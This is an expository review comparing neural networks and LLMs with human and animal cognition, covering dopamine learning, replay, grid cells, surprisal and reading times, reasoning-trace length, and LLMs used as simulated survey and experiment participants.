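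In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, another test from Namboodiri's laboratory, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that two tones each brought sugar water half the time, and then stopped rewarding the first tone. Mice that heard only this tone during the second stage stopped licking, but relearned within a few trials once the rewards returned. Mice that still received rewards after the second tone later relearned the first tone as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% never did. ANCCR predicts this difference, since each reward that the first tone doesn't precede weakens that tone's backward association with reward. Suppressing dopamine neurons when those rewards arrived prevented the memory loss. A recurrent network trained on prediction errors did not reproduce the difference between the groups.

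Neither account has explained all the results. ANCCR makes firmer predictions than TD learning, but one of them was wrong. TD learning fits a wide range of results, but partly because researchers chose its representation of time after seeing the data. If ANCCR is right, the differences between optimistic and pessimistic neurons will need another explanation.

### Forgetting and replay

Neuroscientists learned about memory from something networks did badly. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network in 1989 to add one to other digits, and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it almost immediately lost the ability to add one. McCloskey and Cohen also used a network to imitate an older experiment in which people had learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same first words.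 The people still remembered about half of the first list, while the network remembered almost none of it. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

New learning can overwrite old learning in a neural network because the network stores everything in the same weights. Sharing weights also lets the network generalise, since what it learns about one item changes its response to similar items. Mixing the old examples in with the new ones is one way to prevent this forgetting.

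In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used a problem with neural networks, that new learning can damage old knowledge, to explain why the brain has two memory systems. They trained a network on facts about living things and then taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim and can't fly. Teaching it only about penguins damaged its knowledge of other animals, but gradually mixing penguins in with the earlier examples did not. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the cortex, like the network, has to learn slowly from mixed examples. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and keeps them separate. It later replays them to the cortex, which gradually combines them with existing knowledge.

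According to the theory, the brain must have something that networks lack, because it doesn't forget as they do. A network's failure is usually weak evidence about the brain, but independent evidence supported this particular solution. Damage to the hippocampus was known to prevent people from forming new memories of events while sparing many old ones. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton had also found that hippocampal neurons active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept.

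Later experiments tested parts of the theory in animals. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay in sleeping rats, and the rats became worse at learning where food was in a maze. That supports a role for replay in memory, though it doesn't show that replay protects old knowledge in the cortex. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats that already knew where several flavours of food were buried could learn new locations in one trial, and within two days no longer needed the hippocampus to remember them. This was much faster than the theory seemed to allow. McClelland revised the theory in 2013 after finding that his network, too, could quickly learn facts that fitted what it had already learned. His original example had been misleading because penguins are unusual birds, so facts about them didn't fit the network's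 earlier learning.

Mixed practice also affects people and networks differently. In 2018 Timo Flesch and colleagues taught people to sort pictures of trees by two different rules. People who practised one rule at a time did better on a later mixed test than people who practised both together, whereas ordinary networks needed to practise both together. Teachers therefore can't work out how to arrange a lesson from a theory of why mixed examples protect a network's knowledge.

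Replay has also been useful in AI. Long-Ji Lin had used stored experiences to train reinforcement learning programs by 1992, before the theory of complementary learning systems appeared. In 2015, DeepMind researchers trained a network to play Atari games using a form of replay they described as biologically inspired. The program stored its last million frames of play and learned from random samples of them. Without replay, its score on the game Breakout fell from about 317 to 10. The similarity to the brain was only general, since the hippocampus often replays events in order and the program sampled them at random. Even with replay, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking people's ability to keep learning new things without losing old ones.

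### Grid cells

Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that become active when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described them in rats in 2005. They seem to help with path integration, which means tracking position from one's own speed and direction. In 2018 two groups, one of them at DeepMind, reported that networks trained on path integration developed units with grid-like patterns. This looked like convergence between brains and networks, and suggested that brains have grid cells because the task calls for them.

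In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested how much the appearance of grid-like patterns depended on the researchers' choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Nearly all learned to keep track of position, but only about a tenth of those developed patterns that could count as grid-like.

Whether grids formed depended largely on what the researchers trained the networks to produce. Networks that gave their position as coordinates didn't develop grids. Those that did had learned to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in one part of a room. The grids appeared reliably only if each simulated cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression of about the right size. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that real place cells don't have this pattern. The size of the ring also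 determined the spacing of the grid, so the researchers had in effect chosen the spacing themselves. Rats have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, while the networks usually had only one.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, including Nayebi and Yamins, replied that their theory predicted the low success rate. In 2019 Sorscher's group had worked out mathematically which kinds of simulated place cell should lead to grids, and why triangular patterns should appear when units can't have negative activity. Most of the 11,000 networks used settings for which the theory predicts no grids. They said grids appear reliably with suitable settings.

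That is a fair objection to the figure of one in ten, which depends on which settings the critics included. But the objection also changes the original claim. Path integration alone does not produce grid cells, so the explanation now works only if the brain also meets the extra conditions. Other conditions can produce grids too. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) obtained them with a rule that keeps distances in the network's activity proportional to distances in space. Schaeffer and Fiete themselves, with other colleagues, later used a different objective to train networks that developed grids with several spacings. If several sets of conditions lead to grids, finding grids in a network doesn't show which set applies to the brain.

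### Why the dopamine evidence is stronger

Researchers knew what grid cells looked like before they trained any of these networks, so they could keep adjusting the training until the pattern appeared. Distributional reinforcement learning predicted differences between dopamine neurons that the standard theory gave no reason to expect, and recordings could easily have shown that the differences were only noise. The fit between TD learning and Schultz's original recordings is weaker evidence, like the grid cell results, because the theorists had already seen the data.

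The prediction about optimistic neurons also follows from the learning rule with very few further assumptions. It still holds when the number of units or the size of the rewards changes. The grid result, by contrast, depended on details of the simulated place cells that were not part of the claim about path integration. TD learning has a similar weakness when it needs a particular representation of time to fit an experiment, and its critics have had the most success on this point.

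Direct tests matter most when they target the specific claim. Destroying dopamine neurons weakened the striatum's record of how variable a reward was, as the distributional theory predicts. In 2018 Mariana Gil and colleagues disrupted grid cells in mice and found that the mice became worse at path integration. This is good evidence that grid cells help with path integration, but it doesn't show that learning path integration produces grid cells, which is the idea that came from research on neural networks.

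The direct tests of distributional reinforcement learning used mice, so applying their results to people requires an inference from one species to another. Common ancestry supports that inference, and for the basic prediction error, so do recordings from people. In 2009 Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from the substantia nigra, which contains many dopamine neurons, while patients with Parkinson's disease played a card game during brain surgery. The neurons they identified as probably dopaminergic responded more to unexpected wins than to unexpected losses, while their responses to expected wins and losses differed little.

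## Comparing reading times, effort and development

The dopamine recordings were informative partly because they showed what happened at each moment. Psychologists can seldom record from people's neurons, but they can measure how long people take and see which problems they find hard.

As Sternberg's experiment with lists of digits showed, timing can help to distinguish procedures that give the same answers. Someone adding 47 and 38 in columns has to carry a one, an extra step that 42 plus 36 doesn't need. Someone who looks up both sums in a table takes equally long over each. Response times to 160 problems also rank the problems, and a wrong theory of the process is unlikely to predict that ranking by luck. A wrong theory can still predict it for uninteresting reasons, such as longer problems taking longer to read.

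### Four ways to link a network to a human measure

Researchers need a linking hypothesis about which quantity in a network corresponds to hesitation in a person, because the network itself doesn't hesitate. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, compare four such hypotheses and set out a four-stage procedure for using them. Their example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing one.

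1. Adapt the task. Taylor Webb and colleagues turned the grids into text by replacing each shape with digits for its type, size and colour.
2. Choose a linking hypothesis.
3. Compare the network with people, looking at how accuracy, response times and errors change as the problems get more complex.
4. Repeat the comparison with other networks, or altered versions of the same one, to find out what the match depends on.

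The first stage already involves a compromise. The digits keep the relations between the shapes, but they also tell the LLM which attributes matter, and a person has to notice that in the picture. At the second stage, the four hypotheses look for different things:

| Link | Assumption | In the digit matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | The network represents items alike if people treat them alike | The network's activity reflects the rule behind the grid |
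| Surprisal | Less probable words take people longer | The right digits are more probable than the wrong options |
| Prompted answers | The LLM's reply corresponds to a participant's reply | The LLM chooses the option that people choose |
| Length of the reasoning trace | More tokens before the answer correspond to more time or effort | The LLM writes more on problems that take people longer |

Similarity depends on which layer researchers examine, how they divide the text into tokens and how they measure distance. None of these choices necessarily captures anything psychological. Surprisal differs between LLMs, and even between layers of one LLM. The length of a reasoning trace may be only weakly related to the process that produced the answer.

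Prompted answers need the fewest assumptions about what happens inside the network, but they vary with the wording of the prompt, and some LLMs tend to say yes. The prompt can also set a different task from the one people did. Ulakci et al. (2025), in *Towards a psychology of machines*, asked GPT-4 to rate how memorable it found confusing sentences such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house". It gave higher ratings when the sentence before was about Bill's alcoholism than when it was about golf, and the ratings matched how well 85 people did on a surprise memory test. But GPT-4 didn't have to remember anything, and it may have been judging how well the two sentences fitted together, which also helps people's memory.

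Shah and colleagues recommend trying several links, because a match that appears under only one may be due to the choice of link. They also hope the fourth stage will identify which features a network needs to produce a match. However, as Ong warned, a newer network may produce the match without those features.

### Surprisal and reading times

People spend longer on words they didn't expect. John Hale and Roger Levy turned this observation into surprisal theory, which measures how unexpected a word is by

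surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context).

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) uses the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Suppose an LLM gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit. For a reader who considers 64 cities equally likely, the surprisal is 6 bits. According to surprisal theory, reading time increases linearly with surprisal. If each bit added 4 milliseconds, the LLM's surprisal would predict a delay of 4 milliseconds at "Tupelo", but the reader's delay would be 24 milliseconds.

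To test the theory, researchers track people's eyes as they read, or have them press a key to reveal each word. They predict reading times from simple features such as word length, then add an LLM's surprisal and see how much the prediction improves. In early studies, networks that were better at predicting text also gave better predictions of reading times.

The relationship reversed with larger LLMs. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 LLMs from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights, against key-press times from 181 people reading stories and eye movements from ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest LLM predicted reading times best and each larger one did worse. The larger LLMs particularly underestimated how long people spend on names, other nouns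 and adjectives. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) found that most LLMs of ordinary size gave their best predictions after about two billion tokens of training, then got worse with more.

Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to superhuman memory. LLMs retain an enormous number of facts and phrases from training, so "Tupelo" is highly predictable to them. They also have near-perfect access to everything earlier in the text. When a passage repeats, an LLM predicts the second occurrence almost with certainty, whereas people speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word. Most readers stumble on "The old man the boat" when "man" turns out to be the verb. LLMs predict only mild difficulty with sentences like this, perhaps because they can keep several interpretations open at once.

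Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose a different cause in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They suggest that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and the brain needs at least 110 of those to prepare the eye movement. They estimate that readers decide to leave a word no more than 450 milliseconds after their eyes first land on the previous word. Brain recordings suggest that at that point people are still retrieving the previous word's meaning and have not fully combined it with the rest of the sentence. The expectations that guide eye movements must therefore sometimes rest on a shallow reading of the context.

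Using eye movements from 470 people, Michaelov and Levy found that the frequencies of single words and word pairs correlated with reading times better than the frequencies of longer sequences did. They also followed ten LLMs through training. In almost all cases, an LLM's surprisal matched reading times best when it most resembled these simple statistics.

Limiting how much of the earlier text an LLM can use often improves its predictions of reading times. That doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, because an LLM with a worse memory also has to rely more on neighbouring words.

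The reversal does not always occur. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, trained five sizes of LLM on the same Chinese text and tested them on three collections of eye movements. For a detective novel, surprisal's contribution to predicting total reading time more than doubled from the smallest LLM to the largest. For encyclopaedia-style passages, it fell by about 70%. For news reports, it peaked at a middle size. Factual knowledge helps more with encyclopaedias and news than with a detective novel, which would fit the memory explanation, but in English the reversal also appeared with stories. Resemblance to simple word statistics was associated with better predictions for the news and encyclopaedia texts, but it couldn't explain the result for the novel.

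### Making LLMs less superhuman

Oh and Linzen want researchers who study reading to build LLMs with limitations more like those of human readers. They suggest training an LLM on about as much language as a child encounters and giving it a memory for earlier words that fades or suffers interference. They also suggest training it to spread probability over similar words, so that an LLM unsure of "Tupelo" would still expect a city. Researchers could also remove facts that most readers don't know.

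This proposal has to avoid a circularity that Cotterell (2026) identifies in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*. For any pattern of reading difficulty, some set of word probabilities fits it perfectly. Suppose a context allows only two next words, and reading them takes 1 and 3 units of effort. If each word's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of minus its effort, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the surprisals are 0.32 and 2.32 bits. The surprisals differ by exactly 2, as the efforts do. This counts as a perfect fit because the theory lets the baseline vary from one context to another. The same calculation works for any other efforts.

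Surprisal theory can fail a test only if researchers choose the LLM without looking at the reading times. For two decades their standard, at least in principle, was how well a network predicted text. By that standard, LLMs that predicted text better should also have predicted reading times better, but beyond a certain point they didn't. If researchers now weaken an LLM's memory until its surprisals match the reading times, the match won't support the theory.

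Researchers could set the limits from other evidence instead. Oh and Linzen recommend experiments that ask readers whether they already knew a fact, or that vary how much text separates two mentions of a name. Researchers could use results like these to set which facts are available to the LLM and how fast its memory of earlier text fades, and then test its predictions on new readers. A good match would be evidence that those limits shape people's expectations, but it wouldn't show that people calculate probabilities as a transformer does.

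### Reasoning length and response time

Surprisal suits reading, where each word takes a fraction of a second. For problems that take people many seconds, researchers have turned to reasoning LLMs. Developers reward these models for correct answers, and the models write a long trace of intermediate steps before they reply. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues compared the length of these traces with human response times. They measured the traces in tokens rather than time because a network's running time depends largely on the computer, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

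The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, relational reasoning (if A is taller than B, and B than C), intuitive judgments about causes, and ARC. In ARC, the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another and applies that change to a new one. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives its main results for the LLM DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between the model's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across them. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and LLMs, and ARC took the most.

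The figure of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven averages, and almost any system that works step by step would write more about a grid puzzle than a sum. The correlations within tasks are more informative, provided they don't just reflect question length. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) corrected for question length. 120 people chose the better of two explanations for what happened in the middle of a short story, with 160 stories in all. After the correction, the correlations for seven reasoning LLMs ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained as a reasoning LLM, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. The difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant, so the link may not depend on reasoning training.

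A more serious objection is that the trace may not produce the answer. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that an LLM's internal activity can reveal its answer before it has written any reasoning, and that a trace can leave out the real reason for a choice. De Varda himself told MIT News that the traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens elsewhere in the network.

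In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of the reasoning trace affects accuracy. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at five effort settings, one of which removed the trace, and its accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. They suspect that LLMs write more about hard problems because the examples of hard problems in their training data were longer.

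Hu and Wang reply that the effort setting is a weak test because it mostly caps trace length and hardly changed the length of arithmetic traces. They also found that two LLMs wrote more on the harder version of an arithmetic problem in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger LLM showed the same difference. A general habit of writing more when a problem looks difficult would not easily explain this difference. But the 48 comparisons are 16 comparisons, each repeated at three effort settings that had little effect, and Hu and Wang didn't test the LLMs without a trace, which was the most informative of Vankov's conditions.

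Another result counts against the idea that LLMs simply copy the length of their training examples. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with LLMs trained to imitate a reasoning LLM's traces. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the imitators. If copying were enough, the imitators' correlation should have been higher, although they may also have imitated the traces poorly.

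Even if trace length measures effort, people and LLMs may spend their effort differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed de Varda's data by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the ARC puzzles, people who succeeded took about a quarter longer than people who failed, partly because some who failed had given up early. The LLMs' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones, with more phrases such as "wait" and "actually". Results were in the same direction for intuitive judgments but mixed for relational reasoning, where each LLM made only five to eight errors.

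Wang's comparison is between different people and between different LLMs, so it can't show what one person or one LLM would do on a second attempt. It does show why a correlation across problems is weak evidence of a shared process, because people and LLMs can agree on which puzzles are hard and still follow different rules for when to stop. De Varda and colleagues have replied to critics that they claim only that effort matches a problem's demands in similar ways in people and LLMs, and that they leave open whether the steps are the same.

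### The order of learning

Some developers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, so researchers can also ask whether the network learns abilities in the same order as children. This comparison also needs a linking hypothesis, because the amount of text processed has to stand in for age. Shah and colleagues describe studies that compare checkpoints with children's progress in language, number and reasoning, but they consider even a close match only a correlation.

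There is no good evidence that checkpoints follow the order of child development in general, and the beginning of training looks quite different. As Michaelov and Levy report, LLMs first learn how common individual words are, then which pairs are common, then which triples. An LLM at the first stage would predict "the" almost anywhere. Children hear "the" constantly, but their first words are mostly names for people and things. (They may understand "the" before they say it, so the comparison is a rough one.)

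When children and networks acquire abilities in the same order, the reason may be that some things, such as short sentences and small numbers, are easier for any learner. Shah and colleagues therefore want researchers to change the training, for instance by presenting the same text in a different order. If a theory of how children learn correctly predicts which of the network's abilities then appear earlier or later, that would be better evidence for a shared way of learning than any resemblance between two learning curves.

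## Rerunning psychology experiments with language models as participants

Reading times and reasoning traces give evidence about how people and LLMs reach an answer, but many social scientists only want to know what people would answer. Recruiting participants is slow and expensive, so some researchers prompt an LLM to reply as each participant might, and analyse the replies as if people had given them. Papers often call a group of these simulated participants a "silicon sample".

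### From a prompt to a result

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) presents an early version of the method. A program wrote the start of an experiment's record, and the LLM completed it. In one experiment, a simulated participant named Ms. Olson had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and the program's text stopped just before her answer. The program then changed the name and title to create the next participant.

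The researchers could work out Ms. Olson's answer from the LLM's probabilities, without generating any text. Suppose "grammatical" has a probability of 0.27 and "ungrammatical" 0.63. The two add up to 0.90, which Aher and colleagues call the validity rate, and the simulated Ms. Olson answers "grammatical" in 0.27 / 0.90 = 30% of cases. A low validity rate means the LLM gives most of the probability to other continuations. The researchers reworded their prompts until the rate was close to 1 and only then looked at the results, so they couldn't pick the wording that gave the result they wanted.

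Later studies usually collect written replies. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, above zero so that repeated runs differ. The prompt now tends to contain a persona instead of a name, and this may list a participant's age, politics and job or tell a whole life story. They then run the original statistical test on the simulated answers and compare the outcome with the published human result.

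Aher and colleagues ran four classic experiments on several OpenAI LLMs. The largest LLM reproduced the human findings in three: people reject unfair offers of money, misjudge confusing sentences, and obey an experimenter who tells them to give someone electric shocks. The researchers wrote new sentences and a new obedience scenario in case the LLMs' training data described the originals. In the fourth experiment, participants estimated obscure quantities, on which people's guesses vary widely. With newer LLMs, including GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right number, such as 660 °C for the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues suspect that training LLMs to be truthful caused this "hyper-accuracy distortion".

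### Larger tests

In 2025 Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou published a much larger replication of psychology and management experiments in which participants read a short scenario and say how they would react. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, according to Hoq and Weninger (2026) in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. (A main effect is the average difference that one change makes, and an interaction is when the size of that difference depends on something else, such as the participant's age.) *The AI interviewer* reports that an earlier version covered 154 experiments and gave figures of 76% and 47%. GPT-4's effects were often larger than people's, and some were significant where the original study had found no effect.

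In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on experiments that were mostly not famous. They used 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated people's responses under each condition, and the difference between the simulated responses was the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have been recalling the results. On 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

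Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be too large and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages change people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the LLM predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. These predictions would help a researcher choose the best message but mislead one deciding how many people to recruit, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to 1 / (effect size)². A researcher who plans for an effect twice as large as the real one will recruit about a quarter of the people required.

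Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, got much worse results. They rebuilt 12 well-known studies, including experiments on framing, trust and group loyalty, and tested 45 hypotheses that later human research had supported. They used ten LLMs with four kinds of prompt, simulating 6,588 participants for each combination. Where people had shown an effect, half the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size.

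In the framing problem, people switch from the safe option to the risky one when the wording changes from lives saved to lives lost. The LLMs often preferred the safe option under both wordings. In another study, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves. In the simulations, the median gap was 0.63 points.

Liu and colleagues' results may look so much worse than Cui's partly because most of their LLMs were small or inexpensive versions. Larger models can reproduce more experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions, and a version of the LLM Qwen with 7 billion weights reproduced three of them, while one with 72 billion reproduced seven. Another possible reason is that Cui's experiments were already written scenarios, whereas Liu and colleagues had to turn some laboratory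 tasks into text.

The factor-of-two criterion is also strict, because human studies don't always meet it. The original framing effect was 1.05 on a standard scale, and two of the three later human estimates that Liu and colleagues list are 0.52 and 0.31. Some of the apparent errors in the LLMs' effect sizes may therefore come from errors in the published figures.

### One experiment, three kinds of result

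Hoq and Weninger show how an LLM can get one part of a result right and another part wrong. They had data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some also saw a label giving an AI system's verdict on each headline. They gave three LLMs the same headlines and labels, along with each participant's politics and other details, and analyzed the models' answers the same way as the human ratings.

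| Participants | Gap in rating between own side's headlines and the other side's | Effect of the label | Difference between political groups in the label's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.002 | Negligible |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 0.00 | 0.168 | 0.011 |

The first column is in rating points. The other two give partial η², roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for. All three LLMs changed their ratings in response to the label, so a study that checked only the direction of the effect would count three successful replications. But Llama's response was more than 50 times as strong as people's on this measure. GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on both main effects but did not reproduce the interaction, while the two smaller LLMs exaggerated it.

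Interactions are harder to reproduce because they are differences between effects, so errors in either effect can distort them. Suppose a message changes young people's answers by 0.30 and old people's by 0.20. An LLM that estimates these effects at 0.33 and 0.36 gets both directions right but wrongly predicts that the message works better on old people.

### Too little variation

Simulated answers can also match the human average while varying far too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with real ones on 27 items from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The simulated answers varied less than people's on every item, with about 24% of the human variance overall. On some items about serious moral wrongs, the simulated participants gave almost identical answers.

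Low variance can also distort effect sizes, which psychologists often calculate by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the answers. With 24% of the human variance, the standard deviation is √0.24, or about 0.49, of its human value, so a difference of the right number of points would look about twice as large as it should. Low variance also makes tiny differences statistically significant, which may be one reason simulations with GPT-4 showed effects that the original experiments hadn't. Adding simulated participants makes this worse, because a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error.

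An LLM can match the percentages on each survey question and still get wrong which opinions occur together in the same person. If half of a population favours higher taxes and half favours stricter gun laws, these may be largely the same people or largely different ones. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested how well simulated respondents covered the range of real ones in two surveys. Under the main settings, every LLM did worse than a crude baseline that drew each answer separately and so ignored connections between a person's opinions. Correcting the LLMs' percentages on each question let them beat this baseline, but not a statistical method that also accounted for correlations between questions. Changing the temperature or generating more respondents didn't close the gap.

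Simulating a particular person is harder still. Some researchers build "digital twins" by giving LLMs information about one real individual. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which the twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they represented.

### Contamination

An LLM's training text may contain a test or published findings about it, a problem known as contamination. In a well-known experiment, Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but several actors posing as participants first gave the same wrong answer, and real participants went along with them about a third of the time. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave LLMs a text version with scripted actors, presented as a replication of Asch's experiment in half of the prompts and as an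 ordinary group task in the other half. Bose also wrote a version with the same structure that used strings of invented symbols instead of lines.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but when the prompt named it, the model followed the group 83% of the time with lines and 39% with symbols. In some replies it gave the correct answer and then overrode it. A researcher who used only one kind of prompt would conclude either that this LLM doesn't conform at all or that it conforms far more than people do.

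Naming the experiment made no real difference to how two Llama models responded until the prompt also described the participant as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. The larger model then conformed 46% of the time with lines but only 4% with symbols, as one would expect if it was recalling Asch's experiment, which used lines. Bose acknowledges that the name may act as an instruction to conform, and that the persona is close to being one. The experiment shows that the human-like result depended on the prompt, but not exactly how.

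*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) sensibly recommends testing LLMs on new items to avoid contamination, but new items can change the task. For example, Bose tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. gpt-oss-120b showed no anchoring on real quantities but an almost total effect on invented ones. The number in the prompt is the only information available about an invented quantity, so relying on it is reasonable and need not be a bias.

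### Wording and the choice of LLM

LLMs can miss changes in meaning that matter to people and react to details of presentation that don't. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a study in which Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of moral scenarios while keeping the wording similar. People changed their ratings to fit the new meaning, but the LLMs' ratings barely changed. The paper also describes work by Lutz and colleagues in which small changes to the prompt's format had large effects on the answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a similar finding by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that LLMs' survey answers depend on the order and labels of the options.

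The first kind of failure is more worrying for experiments, because an experiment often consists of changing a few words and measuring the difference. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder and colleagues conclude that LLMs can't simulate people in situations that go too far beyond their training data. They also found that LLMs differ a good deal from one another.

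Two versions of the same product can also differ greatly in how well they predict experimental results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked LLMs to forecast the results of a large study of emotion, gender and social perception. The correlation between the forecasts and the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

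These differences give researchers many ways to get the answer they want. Ten LLMs and four kinds of persona already make 40 combinations, before any changes to the temperature or wording. Someone who tries them all and reports the one closest to the human data will overstate how well that combination would do on a new experiment. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a different combination performed best in each of the three areas of psychology. Adding life stories to the personas improved agreement with people on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 11, so no kind of persona was best overall. Researchers can limit the problem by fixing the prompt before they see the results, as Aher and colleagues did.

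### Whose answers the LLM gives

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that in earlier research, LLMs' opinions were closest to those of younger, liberal people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. The bias can go the other way when an LLM plays a role, so one that leans liberal without a persona may still be slightly better at predicting what changes Republicans' minds. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were broadly accurate across groups, but somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

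The gaps are larger where there is less text to learn from. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had an LLM predict the outcomes of experiments in everyday settings, and it was correct about 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that it did worse on studies about gender and on those outside Western countries.

Telling the LLM to play a member of another group doesn't necessarily fix this. Lin describes a study in which GPT-4, told to play adults from the United States and South Korea, reproduced personality differences between the two countries, while GPT-3.5 did not. Psychologists had already published those differences, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could find an unknown one. An LLM playing a persona may also give the answers that people associate with a group instead of the varied answers its members would give.

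### New conditions

*Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) examines a related method. Researchers give an LLM a description of each experimental task, take the list of numbers the LLM uses to represent it, and fit a regression that predicts people's responses from those numbers. The regressions seemed accurate, but under new experimental conditions some predictions were very wrong, and some reversed the true relationship.

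Suppose people judge how serious various illnesses are, and the more serious illnesses happen to have longer descriptions. A regression could predict the judgments well from the length of the text alone. If the researchers wrote long descriptions of mild illnesses, the regression would wrongly predict that people judge them to be serious. Holding out some of the original descriptions wouldn't expose the mistake, because length and seriousness go together in those too. The study reports that standard validation missed the failures for this kind of reason, much as shuffled splits hid a problem in the brain-recording studies. Researchers need to hold out whole conditions, preferably ones that separate the feature they care about from whatever usually accompanies it.

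The *Nature* study is somewhat reassuring because GPT-4 did well on experiments it couldn't have read about. But those experiments were of a familiar kind, in which Americans read a short text and answer survey questions.

### The argument over substitution

In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues published a guarded case for using LLMs in place of participants. According to *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), they suggested using LLMs to generate hypotheses and try out new designs. They also hoped to learn about human cognition, assuming that an LLM trained on so much human text will respond much as people do. The first two uses are easy to defend, since researchers would still run the study on people. The third depends on that assumption, which all these replications were meant to test.

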